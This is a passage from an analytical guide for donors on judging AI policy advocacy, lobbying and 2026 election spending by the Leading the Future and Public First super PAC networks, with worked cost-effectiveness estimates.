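In the upper row, each donor believes that its $1 million bought a victory worth $2 million, but together they spent $3 million on it. In the lower row, no group was necessary, so none can claim any counterfactual effect, and the provision would have passed if all three had done nothing.

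The shares in the last column come from the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each group's share is the average of what it would add on joining the effort, taken over every order in which the groups could have joined. The shares add up to the value of the win, and they are useful for judging whether a whole campaign was worth its cost. A donor deciding whether to fund one more group should look instead at what that group would add to the work others are already going to do.

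The shares need not be equal. Suppose defeating the moratorium required Blackburn to abandon the deal, and either LawAI's analysis or Bannon's pressure alone would have persuaded her. The Shapley value gives her two-thirds of the credit and LawAI and Bannon a sixth each. If persuading her took both, each of the three would get a third. LawAI's share doubles even though its work and the vote are the same in both cases, and only Blackburn and her staff could say which case is closer to the truth.

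A donor who funds several groups in a coalition can check for double counting by asking each one separately how likely the result would have been without its work. If five groups each say they raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points, their claims total 200 points, twice the largest possible effect. The groups may all be honest, but the donor cannot add their figures to find out what the grants achieved.

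## Judging campaign donations and election spending

Election advertising can produce a law only if it changes enough votes to decide the race. The winner then has to do something about AI that the loser would not have done, and that action has to help a bill become law.

Because every step has to succeed, the chances multiply. Suppose, as an invented example, that $1 million raises a candidate's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, that the candidate has a 40 per cent chance of doing something useful for a bill that the rival would not, and that doing it would raise the bill's chance of passing by 2 points. The $1 million then adds 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.04 of a percentage point, to the bill's chance of passing. Whatever the real figures, if both candidates would do the same for the bill, the donation cannot help it by changing who holds the seat.

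Election money may also influence politicians elsewhere, who see what happened to the candidate and adjust their own positions.

### What research has found about each step

Campaigns change few minds in general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted a randomly chosen group of voters and left the rest alone. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Persuasion worked better in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party to choose a candidate.

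Most of those experiments tested letters, phone calls and doorstep visits. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, covers elections from 2000 to 2018. It found that television advertising moved votes, and moved more in races for lower offices than in presidential races, probably because voters know less about the candidates in those races. The effect may not last. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) got a Texas governor's campaign to randomly vary its television advertising across the state. The ads strongly raised his support, but most of the gain soon disappeared.

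AI donors therefore have the best chance of changing a result in a primary between little-known candidates, with advertising close to the vote.

*Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler, 2004) used very close House elections to study what determines how a district's member votes. The winner's party made a large difference, but the member's electoral strength made almost none. This suggests that replacing legislators changes votes more than threatening their seats does. However, the study measured votes on mostly partisan questions, and AI regulation divides both parties, so members may be more willing to change their position on it.

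The evidence that contributions buy votes in Congress is weak. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In about three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect on legislators' votes or had the opposite of the expected effect. Donors also tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes contributions look more powerful than they are. But studies of floor votes don't measure other ways of helping donors, such as a committee chair never scheduling a markup for a bill they oppose.

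Contributions do seem to help donors get meetings. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) describes an experiment with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given to campaigns. The group told a random subset of the offices that these people were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any legislation.

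### What the two networks spent

Reports on the 2026 elections give very different totals for the same groups, mostly because they count different things. NDTV Profit puts spending by Leading the Future, the network that wants light national rules, at $54 million or more. It puts spending by Public First, the network that wants stronger safeguards, at over $63 million, but that is the group's own figure. The totals in FEC filings are much lower. They cover independent expenditures, which are money that outside groups spend to elect or defeat a federal candidate.

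| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported in the press | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Independent expenditures in FEC data | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest amount on one candidate | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The two figures for Leading the Future are consistent. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) reports that the network spent $27.38 million on primaries, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports about $10 million more for the general election. The sum almost exactly matches the $37.3 million that Citation Needed calculates from FEC filings. The network also raised about $75 million and had just over $20 million left, so it spent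 roughly $55 million in all. The press total therefore probably includes salaries, other overheads and state races, such as more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship.

Public First's total is harder to check. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) lists $18.49 million in independent expenditures by Public First's Democratic arm, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists $7.88 million by its Republican arm. The network also gave $3 million to a separate committee supporting Scott Wiener. That leaves more than $33 million of the claimed $63 million. The parent nonprofit, Public First Action, may have spent the rest on staff, state races or advertising about AI policy, and donors should ask for a breakdown.

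Claims about money raised also need checking. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), but its FEC report for that year listed only $50.3 million (Leading the Future, 2026). The rest may have been pledges or gifts to its affiliated nonprofit. Pledges can be withdrawn, as when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million gift after many of the company's employees objected.

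Adding up the receipts of a network's committees can also count the same money twice. Public First's three super PACs reported total receipts of about $34 million, but more than $4 million of that was transfers from the lead committee to the other two. Of the remaining $30 million or so, about $24 million came from Public First Action, which does not name its donors.

Describing the two networks as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, as many reports do, is too simple. Brockman and his wife personally gave Leading the Future $25 million, but its biggest backers are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given Public First Action millions of dollars on condition that the money is not used for elections. The gift could still help the election effort by paying for other work, which would free the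 nonprofit's unrestricted money for elections. Several Anthropic employees, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave personally to the super PACs.

### Why win rates say little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's 59 per cent. The gap mostly reflects which races each network entered.

Suppose a super PAC backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance. Even if its money has no effect, about 43 of the 48 should win, or 90 per cent. A group that backed only candidates with an even chance, and raised each one's chance to 60 per cent, should expect only 60 per cent of them to win, even though its money helped them and the super PAC's money made no difference.

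The record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, shows how much a win rate can mislead. A spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, used slightly different totals and grouped the races by how close they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million in spending backed losing candidates.

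The table makes a similar comparison for the AI networks, using the general election races that *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) and *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) identify as competitive. The amounts include money spent in the primaries.

| Race | Network | Candidate it favoured | Approximate spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
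| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | Darline Graham (Republican) | $5.2 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th | Public First | Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000, plus $740,000 against a primary rival | Lost |
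| Alabama 2nd | Public First | Rhett Marques (Republican) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | $599,000, all against his opponent | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $263,000 | Won |

Leading the Future won one of its four contests and Public First won two of its four, so the large gap in their overall records does not appear in these races. The list is too short to rank the networks, and it may leave out contested seats where they spent little.

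Party explains these results better than AI money does. Democrats won six of the seven races, all but Nebraska, where Ricketts faced an independent. In a year when Democrats took both chambers, the record of a network that had backed more Republicans in close seats would have looked worse, whatever effect its ads had.

November results are also the wrong test for money spent in a primary. Public First helped Marques win his party's nomination, and he then lost the general election. In a district that one party always wins, the primary may be the only real contest. Nearly three-quarters of Leading the Future's independent expenditures went to primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won their primaries. Only Jesse Jackson Jr., on whom it spent $1.4 million in Illinois, had lost. But many of the candidates that AI groups support are incumbents, who usually win. Before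 the election, White (2026) found in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that none of the major crypto and AI networks had backed an underdog.

Giving to a sure winner can make sense if the aim is access. A reporter quoted in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) suggested that the industry wanted a few friends in Congress, since stopping a bill can be as useful as passing one. An evaluator should then ask what the recipients do in office. Donalds publicly supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose. The network spent $1.1 million on Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, who called for federal guardrails after winning. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who got nearly $600,000, stressed American innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to the network's position.

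### The fight over Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. He was running in a crowded Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. He was then far behind the leaders, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Nathan Calvin of Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits. On 23 June he finished second, a few thousand votes behind Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent.

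Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million supporting Bores. Other groups raised the pro-Bores total to about $19 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* gives lower figures, with over $18 million in total and roughly $12 million from Public First. Both articles appeared within days of the vote, before later filings were available.

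Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one and still lost. But the former mayor Michael Bloomberg also gave $10 million to help Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that made the two sides' spending almost equal, so the race is weak evidence of what Public First's money could do.

Bores may have risen from single digits to a close second because of publicity from the attack, the advertising on his side, his own campaign, or voters abandoning weaker candidates. An evaluator could narrow this down by comparing the dates of polls and advertising purchases. Any rise between November and Public First's first advertisement must have had a cause other than the network's advertising. If most of the rise came afterwards, there is a stronger case for crediting the network.

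Even if Bores had won, federal law might have changed little. Lasher also sponsored the RAISE Act, promised to pursue much the same agenda, and wants a moratorium on building data centres. Bores would probably have spent more time on AI and might have drafted bills that Lasher will not, so safety donors still had some reason to back him, but much less than in a race where the likely winner opposed regulation. Public First put 57 per cent of its independent expenditures into this race. Its next largest sum on a single candidate was $1.62 million for Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who won her primary.

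Public First's Brad Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". He argued that the race had shown how much money the AI safety movement could raise and had pushed OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Politico that this was spin, and that people only need to spin when they don't succeed.

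Carson had an obvious reason to say it, but some later events support him. Someone familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico after the primary that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. That prediction is consistent with Citation Needed's data, which show that all $8.2 million the network spent opposing candidates went against Bores. Brockman then withdrew his gift. In October the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

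Carson's claim that his network caused this retreat has less support. Public anger about data centres was growing, which gave the industry another reason to avoid attention. By June, the White House had also become more interested in regulating frontier models. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures, suggested that Leading the Future should perhaps have backed Bores, since Lasher could be worse for the industry. If so, attacking Bores was a mistake regardless of what Public First did. But Leading the Future might have looked far more powerful if Bores had received no outside help and finished a distant third.

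### Candidates who won after writing AI laws

Wiener and Rutinel are the most visible successes for AI safety donors. Each wrote a major state AI law and won a House seat in November with help from Public First, but the case for crediting the money with the win differs between them.

Wiener ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win, so the $3 million for the committee supporting him mattered only if it helped him beat opponents who would have done less about AI. Many San Francisco politicians favour regulating technology companies. The likely gain was therefore a member of Congress with unusual experience of writing AI law rather than an extra vote for regulation.

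Rutinel, who had made his work on AI law central to his campaign, won a competitive Colorado seat from a Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Public First spent $599,000 against Evans, and a super PAC called You Can Push Back spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in his primary. This spending is more likely to have had a real effect, because Rutinel and Evans probably differ more on AI than Wiener and his opponents did. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and Rutinel might have won without the advertising. The primary money could have mattered more if another Democrat who cared less about AI would otherwise have won the nomination and the seat.

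How much credit Public First's $1.6 million deserves for Foushee's win depends on how close her primary was, and reports disagree. NDTV Profit says she won narrowly, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) says she won easily. An evaluator should look up the actual margin before giving that credit.

Republican Doug Fiefia, whose Utah transparency bill had died after the White House opposed it, won his June primary-day contest for a state Senate seat, and Axios reported that he had won election. He had campaigned openly against money from AI super PACs and technology billionaires, and he said he would keep working on AI in the Senate. His win shows that a Republican could defy both the White House and the industry on AI and still win, which is useful evidence about whether politicians need to fear doing so. There is no sign that AI safety donations decided the race,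 so his win is not evidence about their effect.

### Fairshake and the threat of opposition

The crypto industry offers the best precedent for turning election money into a federal law. Its super PAC Fairshake spent about $133 million on the 2024 elections, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing*. CNBC gives $200 million, which may be the amount raised. The industry spent $40.1 million on that year's Ohio Senate race, in which Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chair of the Banking Committee, lost his seat. Fairshake immediately claimed credit. In July 2025, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

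The Senate passed the bill by 68 votes to 30. Brown's successor voted for it, as did Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, two Democrats whom the industry had spent about $10 million each to help. If all three had voted no, the bill would still have had 65 votes, more than the 60 it needed, so replacing senators does not explain why the law passed.

If Fairshake's money changed the outcome, it must have done so through other senators, particularly the 16 other Democrats who voted yes. Some of them may have feared that Fairshake would spend against them as it had against Brown. But Trump and most Republicans supported the bill, the industry also lobbied heavily, and some Democrats thought stablecoins needed rules. Democrats had also blocked the bill from advancing in May 2025 while they negotiated changes, so any fear of Fairshake did not stop them from resisting. Interviews with their staff would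 help show how often Fairshake came up when they decided how to vote.

Fairshake's reputation has since suffered. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. It also spent over $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, but she won the primary and then the general election. White concludes that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear the network. The 2026 results should also lower estimates of how much its money affected the 2024 elections, since Brown lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a good year for Democrats.

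Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and shares a strategist with it. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued on the eve of the New York primary that the crypto industry's strategy does not work for AI. One difference is that AI has rich donors on both sides, so a candidate attacked by one network can expect help from the other. Voters' attitudes also differ. In NBC's election-day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so an attack from an AI super PAC can help the candidate it targets. This advantage is limited, since respondents to an earlier Blue Rose Research survey ranked AI only 29th in importance among 39 issues.

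Bores's defeat does not seem to have scared many members of Congress. A month later, six of them introduced the FRONTIER Act, and 29 had joined the House AI safety caucus by November. But deterrence is hard to measure from public actions, because a member who quietly decides to avoid the subject leaves no record. A better test would compare members a super PAC could plausibly threaten, such as those facing competitive primaries, with otherwise similar members it could not. If the threat works, the first group should sponsor fewer AI bills.

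### Whether either network got its law

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither the national framework that Leading the Future wanted nor the federal safeguards that Public First wanted. Carson told CNBC that he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal approach, so one law might satisfy parts of both demands, but Congress had not passed such a law either.

It is too early to judge the money spent on winning seats by the laws it produces, because the new members do not take office until January 2027. The GENIUS Act became law about eight months after the 2024 elections. For the AI networks, the same interval would end in July 2027. Crypto's larger bill, on digital asset markets, has taken longer and cleared the Senate Banking Committee only in May 2026, a year and a half after the elections that were thought to have won Congress over.

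Public First might also claim some credit for the laws that Congress did not pass. Its election spending cannot explain the Senate's rejection of the moratorium in July 2025, because neither network existed then. The spending had barely begun when Congress left preemption out of the defence bill that December. It could have contributed in 2026, when Republican leaders kept looking for a way to override state laws and did not find one, but so could the opponents who had already won twice and were still active.

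Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Preempting state AI laws usually takes 60 votes too. A few friendly senators can help the network block new federal requirements, but they cannot pass the national framework it asked for on their own, and the states can keep legislating in the meantime.

### The case for small direct gifts

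Some AI safety donors give directly to candidates instead. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. The average donor gave over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000. Anthropic employees gave the most to Bores, who received $186,000, and Wiener, who received more than $110,000.

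A campaign can use this hard money more flexibly than a super PAC can use its funds. It can hire staff, hold events and choose its own message, while a super PAC may run an advertisement that hurts the candidate it supports. Federal law also entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to a television station's lowest advertising rate shortly before an election. If a super PAC pays twice as much for the same slot, a $3,500 gift to the campaign buys as much airtime as $7,000 given to the super PAC.

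The $3,500 cap gives ordinary donors another advantage, because it applies to billionaires too. A large funder can easily replace a small donor's gift to a nonprofit, but cannot replace a hundred people's gifts to a campaign with one large cheque.

The likely effect of one gift is still tiny. Steven Levitt (1994) compared House candidates who faced each other more than once, which helps separate the effect of money from the appeal of the candidates. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point. That sum is worth roughly $250,000 today, so a $3,500 gift would add less than 0.005 percentage points.

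If the candidate's share of a two-way vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent, the gift has at most about a 1 in 2,100 chance of changing the winner. At that rate, donors would have to give at least $7.5 million for each additional seat they could expect to win. The chance is near zero in a race that is not close. A gift might do several times better in a primary between unknown candidates, or early in a campaign that cannot yet afford staff, but Levitt's study did not cover those cases.

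Hard money did not win Bores his race either, though he received more of it from Anthropic's employees than anyone else did. His opponents used Public First's support to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires. Transformer suggests that many individual gifts put voters off less, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested this on AI donations.

### What to check in the new Congress

From January 2027, donors can start checking what the winners do. Before then, they should write down what they expect from each member they supported, and what they think the defeated opponent would have done. By the end of 2027, they can find out whether the member:

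- obtained a seat on a committee that handles AI bills, such as House Energy and Commerce;
- sponsored or cosponsored a bill that matches the donor's legislative ask;
- voted against preemption that would remove stronger state laws, or for it if that was the donor's aim;
- took a position on AI that the member's own party leaders opposed;
- did more on AI than members of the same party from similar districts who had no help from AI donors.

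The last comparison is the most useful, because a Democratic majority may produce many AI bills no matter who paid for the advertising. If Rutinel cosponsors a bill that nearly every other new Democrat cosponsors, his donors learn little about what their money achieved. They would learn more if he got an audit requirement into a bill whose other sponsors had left it out.

Donors to both networks can already hold members to their public statements. Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, promised after the election to demand federal transparency, accountability and technical standards for generative AI. McAdams, whom Leading the Future spent $1.1 million to help elect, said he wanted federal guardrails, and the group's donors will find out whether he supports the rules they hoped to avoid.

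## Deciding which groups and candidates to fund

Donors can hold an advocacy group or a candidate to what they expected only if they wrote it down before giving. A written forecast also lets donors compare a lobbying campaign with a research grant or a gift to a candidate, by estimating how much each would change the chance that the same law passes.

### What to record before giving

The table shows what a donor might write down before funding an invented $2 million lobbying campaign.

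| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Legislative ask | Congress requires yearly independent audits of the largest frontier developers by the end of 2028 |
| Chance of enactment without the grant | 8% |
| Chance of enactment with the grant | 11% |
| Signs expected by set dates | A sponsor on the main committee by June 2027, a cosponsor from the other party by December 2027 and a markup by June 2028 |
| What would end support | No sponsor by December 2027, or the group backs a bill that removes stronger state audit rules |
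| Ways it could do harm | The campaign provokes a larger industry campaign, or the final law displaces better state laws |

The share of bills at the same stage that become law is a reasonable starting point for estimating how likely a bill is to pass with the grant and without it. The applicant benefits from a large gap between the two estimates, so the donor should also ask for estimates from someone who will not receive the money.

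The chances a donor gives to early signs of progress should be consistent with the overall forecast. Suppose the donor thinks the bill has a 30 per cent chance of a markup by June 2028, a 33 per cent chance of becoming law if it gets one and a 1.5 per cent chance if it does not. The overall chance is then 0.30 × 33 + 0.70 × 1.5, or about 11 per cent, which matches the table. If June 2028 passes without a markup, the estimate falls to 1.5 per cent, and the donor should decide whether to make another grant without regard to the money already spent.

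Donors also risk ending their support too early. The European AI & Society Fund reports in *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* that many of its grantees' court and advocacy wins in 2025 took years of continuous work, and cites this as a reason for sustained grants that groups can spend as they choose. A donor can make such grants and still set dates to check for progress. The early checks should look for things a competent group can achieve even in a bad year, such as finding a sponsor for a bill.

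### Estimating the effect of a grant

A simple formula combines the main estimates:

**Expected effect = change in the probability of enactment × share of the ask enacted × chance that the law lasts and is enforced**

Suppose the $2 million campaign raises the law's chance of passing from 8 to 11 per cent, and the law would contain half of the ask and have a 70 per cent chance of lasting. If a full law is one that contains the whole ask and stays in force, the campaign's expected effect is 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.0105 of a full law. The campaign therefore costs about $190 million per full law. This figure is a rate for comparing grants that pursue the same ask, or asks that would do about as much good, and not a sum that would buy a law.

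The next table changes one input at a time, using invented low and high values.

| Input | Low and high values | Cost per full law |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | 0.5 to 6 points | $1.14 billion to $95 million |
| Share of the ask enacted | 25% to 75% | $381 million to $127 million |
| Chance of lasting | 50% to 90% | $267 million to $148 million |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling any of them doubles the effect. The change in probability matters most because it is the hardest to estimate. It is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the chance of success is 8 per cent without the grant, and 9 per cent with it instead of 11, the effect is only a third as large. A donor with a day for research should usually spend it on this input, for example by asking legislative staff what the group would add to work already under way.

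The formula doesn't count the benefit when a group improves a bill that would have passed anyway. Suppose the law would contain 50 per cent of what the group asked for with the campaign, but only 40 per cent without it. The expected effect is then 0.11 × 0.5 × 0.7 minus 0.08 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.016, which is roughly one and a half times the simple formula's result.

The donor also has to subtract possible harm. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the campaign provokes opponents into a fight that cuts the bill's chances to 6 per cent. The average chance with the grant then falls to 10 per cent, the gain shrinks from 3 points to 2, and the cost rises to about $286 million per full law. If there is also a 15 per cent chance that the law does harm equal to half the good of a full law, perhaps by displacing stronger state rules, each enactment is worth 0.85 × 0.35 − 0.15 × 0.5, or about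 0.22 of a full law, and the cost reaches about $450 million. If the chance of such harm is above 41 per cent, the campaign does more harm than good, and the harm grows the more the campaign raises the bill's chances.

### A published forecast of Alex Bores's race

Few donors publish forecasts like this, but Eric Neyman (2025) did in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, which appeared on the day Bores announced his run for Congress. Neyman gave Bores a 20 per cent chance of winning and estimated that each extra $85,000 donated that day would raise that chance by one percentage point.

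He put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 per cent, and the cost of winning one more vote at $300. On those figures, $300,000 buys 1,000 votes and adds 1.6 percentage points to Bores's chance of winning, which is about $188,000 a point. He then treated launch-day money as 2.5 times as valuable as money given in 2026, because a strong first total attracts endorsements, and took off 10 per cent for the risk that a large total would bring more spending from the industry's super PAC.

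Michael Dickens, an independent donor who reviews AI safety groups, rebuilt the model in *Epistemic Spot Check* (2025) using ranges instead of single figures. He thought the structure was reasonable but found much more uncertainty, with a 50 per cent chance that the true cost of a point was between $36,000 and $380,000. The cost per vote contributed most to this uncertainty, since his range for it spanned a factor of ten. He also thought the 10 per cent discount for provoking opponents was too small.

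Dickens pointed out that the model ends at the election and does not estimate how a member of Congress changes the law. Neyman had separately guessed what a win would be worth. He assumed that wise government decisions on AI would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 5 percentage points compared with unwise ones, and that Congress accounts for a tenth of the importance of those decisions. He also assumed that Bores would make Congress 2 per cent better on AI, and that his influence outside Congress, for instance in a later cabinet post, would double his effect. Multiplied together, these numbers give a reduction in risk of 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. All four are personal judgements, and if each were three times too high, the true figure would be 81 times smaller.

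In his April 2026 *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30 per cent but lowered his estimate of a donation's value. He now estimated that a $3,500 donation would win about five votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. Each percentage point would therefore cost almost $350,000, four times the launch-day figure. Donations no longer had the launch-day advantage, and both sides were spending more than he had expected.

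Bores lost with 35 per cent to Micah Lasher's 39, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Neyman's forecast had made a loss more likely than a win, so the result is only weak evidence against it. The model's inputs, such as its cost per vote, are easier to check. Recent primaries in the district drew about 90,000 voters, and on that turnout Bores lost by about 3,600 votes. At Neyman's April rate of $700 a vote, another $2.5 million would have closed the gap, but that rate is probably far too low for the last few million dollars spent. Outside groups spent about $19 million for Bores, which at $700 a vote would have won 27,000 votes, or most of his total. A donor making a similar forecast in 2028 should start from a higher figure.

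### Research, lobbying, candidates and super PACs

The four main ways to give suit different stages of work on a law.

| Route | How it can advance an ask | Main weakness | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) research | Produces legal text and evidence that others can use | Often has nobody to take the work to legislators | A bill or rule that used earlier work |
| 501(c)(4) lobbying | Finds sponsors, negotiates text and fights harmful provisions | Much of the work is confidential | Edits that offices accepted, and staff who will confirm them |
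| Direct gift to a candidate | Helps elect a likely sponsor | Matters only in a close race | Recent polls and the rival's position on the ask |
| Super PAC | Pays for advertising on a large scale | Can draw equal spending from opponents | A full breakdown of spending and reasons for choosing each race |

Research is most valuable when a legislator needs an answer that nobody has worked out, as when LawAI analysed the moratorium deal overnight. If good proposals already exist but no legislator has agreed to sponsor them, the next dollar should go to lobbying. Election spending makes sense when current legislators will not sponsor the proposal but a candidate who is likely to win would.

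Tax law favours donations to research. Since 2026, donors in the top federal bracket have saved at most 35 cents per deductible dollar, and donors who itemise cannot deduct the first part of their giving, up to 0.5 per cent of their income. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity therefore saves 35 per cent of $975,000, so the gift costs about $659,000 after tax. This is why people often say that a deductible $1 million costs a top-rate donor about $650,000. State taxes change the figure, as does giving shares instead of cash.

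For the same personal cost, the donor could give $659,000 to a 501(c)(4). Lobbying is a better choice than research only if it does at least 1.5 times as much good per dollar. The tax advantage can disappear for smaller gifts. A donor with an income of $3 million who gives away only $15,000 in a year gets no deduction, so giving to research costs the same as giving to lobbying.

Some advocates argue that individuals should fund lobbying because foundations cannot. The tax on lobbying deters private foundations, and most money in donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts that many wealthy people use, cannot go to political groups. Individuals can give from their ordinary savings without these restrictions. The argument is strong where large funders are legally barred, but some of them also have money that is not restricted in this way. Open Philanthropy considered funding the Center for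 AI Policy, a 501(c)(4), and turned it down on the merits. The shortage of political funding may also shrink soon. Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when their employers go public, and to spend some of the money on politics.

Other donors think giving to candidates and political committees is better still. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (2025), wrote that some of these gifts seemed five times as effective as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. He offered details privately to people ready to give at least $20,000, so most donors could not check the estimate. He had also commented on Neyman's post before it appeared, so their similar conclusions should not count as independent.

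A direct gift to a candidate can cost less than its face value because part of it may be refunded. Neyman advised supporters to give Bores $7,000, half of it for the general election. The campaign would have to refund that half if Bores lost the primary, which Neyman thought 80 per cent likely, but until then it would make the campaign's fundraising total look stronger. Neyman dropped the advice in April, after the last quarterly fundraising deadline before the primary. Only US citizens and permanent residents can give to candidates, so foreign donors have fewer choices.

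### How funders and reviewers choose

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, shows what one of the largest funders looks for. It lists six criteria:

- a plausible account of how the project would reduce catastrophic risk;
- a record of managing similar work;
- good strategic judgement;
- awareness of what could go wrong;
- a reasonable budget for the aims;
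- a suitable scale, usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first grant.

First grants typically run for one or two years, and the funder considers renewal once it has more evidence of success. This makes sense when the first forecast is unreliable, because a small grant limits the loss and lets the funder learn about the group.

The list partly addresses Jason Green-Lowe's complaint that AI safety funders never said what they wanted. But it gives no weights and does not mention enacted law. Most applicants rejected at the first stage will get no feedback, so a group could fail without learning which criterion it had missed. The six subjects the call covered, such as policy development and legal research, also favour people who write and test proposals over people who lobby for them.

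In September 2025 Michael Dickens finished a survey for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which he identified 77 organisations working on AI risk and related problems. He concluded that advocacy aimed at getting policies adopted was neglected compared with both technical and policy research. Two months later he announced in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens 2025) that he would give $40,000 to PauseAI US, a 501(c)(3) that organises protests and letter-writing campaigns.

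He wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He does not expect the plan to work but thinks every alternative is worse. He still values modest laws that could lead towards a ban, such as whistleblower protection and monitoring of computing power. In choosing groups, he looked for:

- a clear and public focus on extinction risk;
- openness about what the group does;
- a shortage of money from other funders.

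PauseAI US did well on all three, and no large grantmaker supported it. Dickens had also reviewed research on protests and found good evidence that nationwide peaceful protests have an effect, but no good evidence that small ones do. He admitted that the group's protests had produced no large visible result in the previous year, and counted this slightly against them.

Dickens thought PauseAI US's letter-writing campaigns might turn out to be its most important work. The group had asked supporters to write to Congress against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and later in support of the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would require federal testing of advanced models. Dickens believed that no other group was running such campaigns, but ARI had helped collect more than 25,000 petitions against the same moratorium. If other groups can organise the letters, a gift to PauseAI US adds less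 than he thought.

Most of his charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, so he ranked 501(c)(4)s and candidates separately, and he could not choose one in time for the end-of-year giving season. He tentatively favoured ControlAI because it was the most open and the most focused on extinction. He credited Encode with a good record on California's bills. He worried that the AI Policy Network, another lobbying group, described AI as a contest with hostile countries, and that ARI disclosed little about its work. An ARI contact told him that the group's political action committee depended on small donors because the law caps gifts. He asked whether the weak state laws that Bores and Scott Wiener had sponsored were useful, and whether the two would propose stronger ones in Congress.

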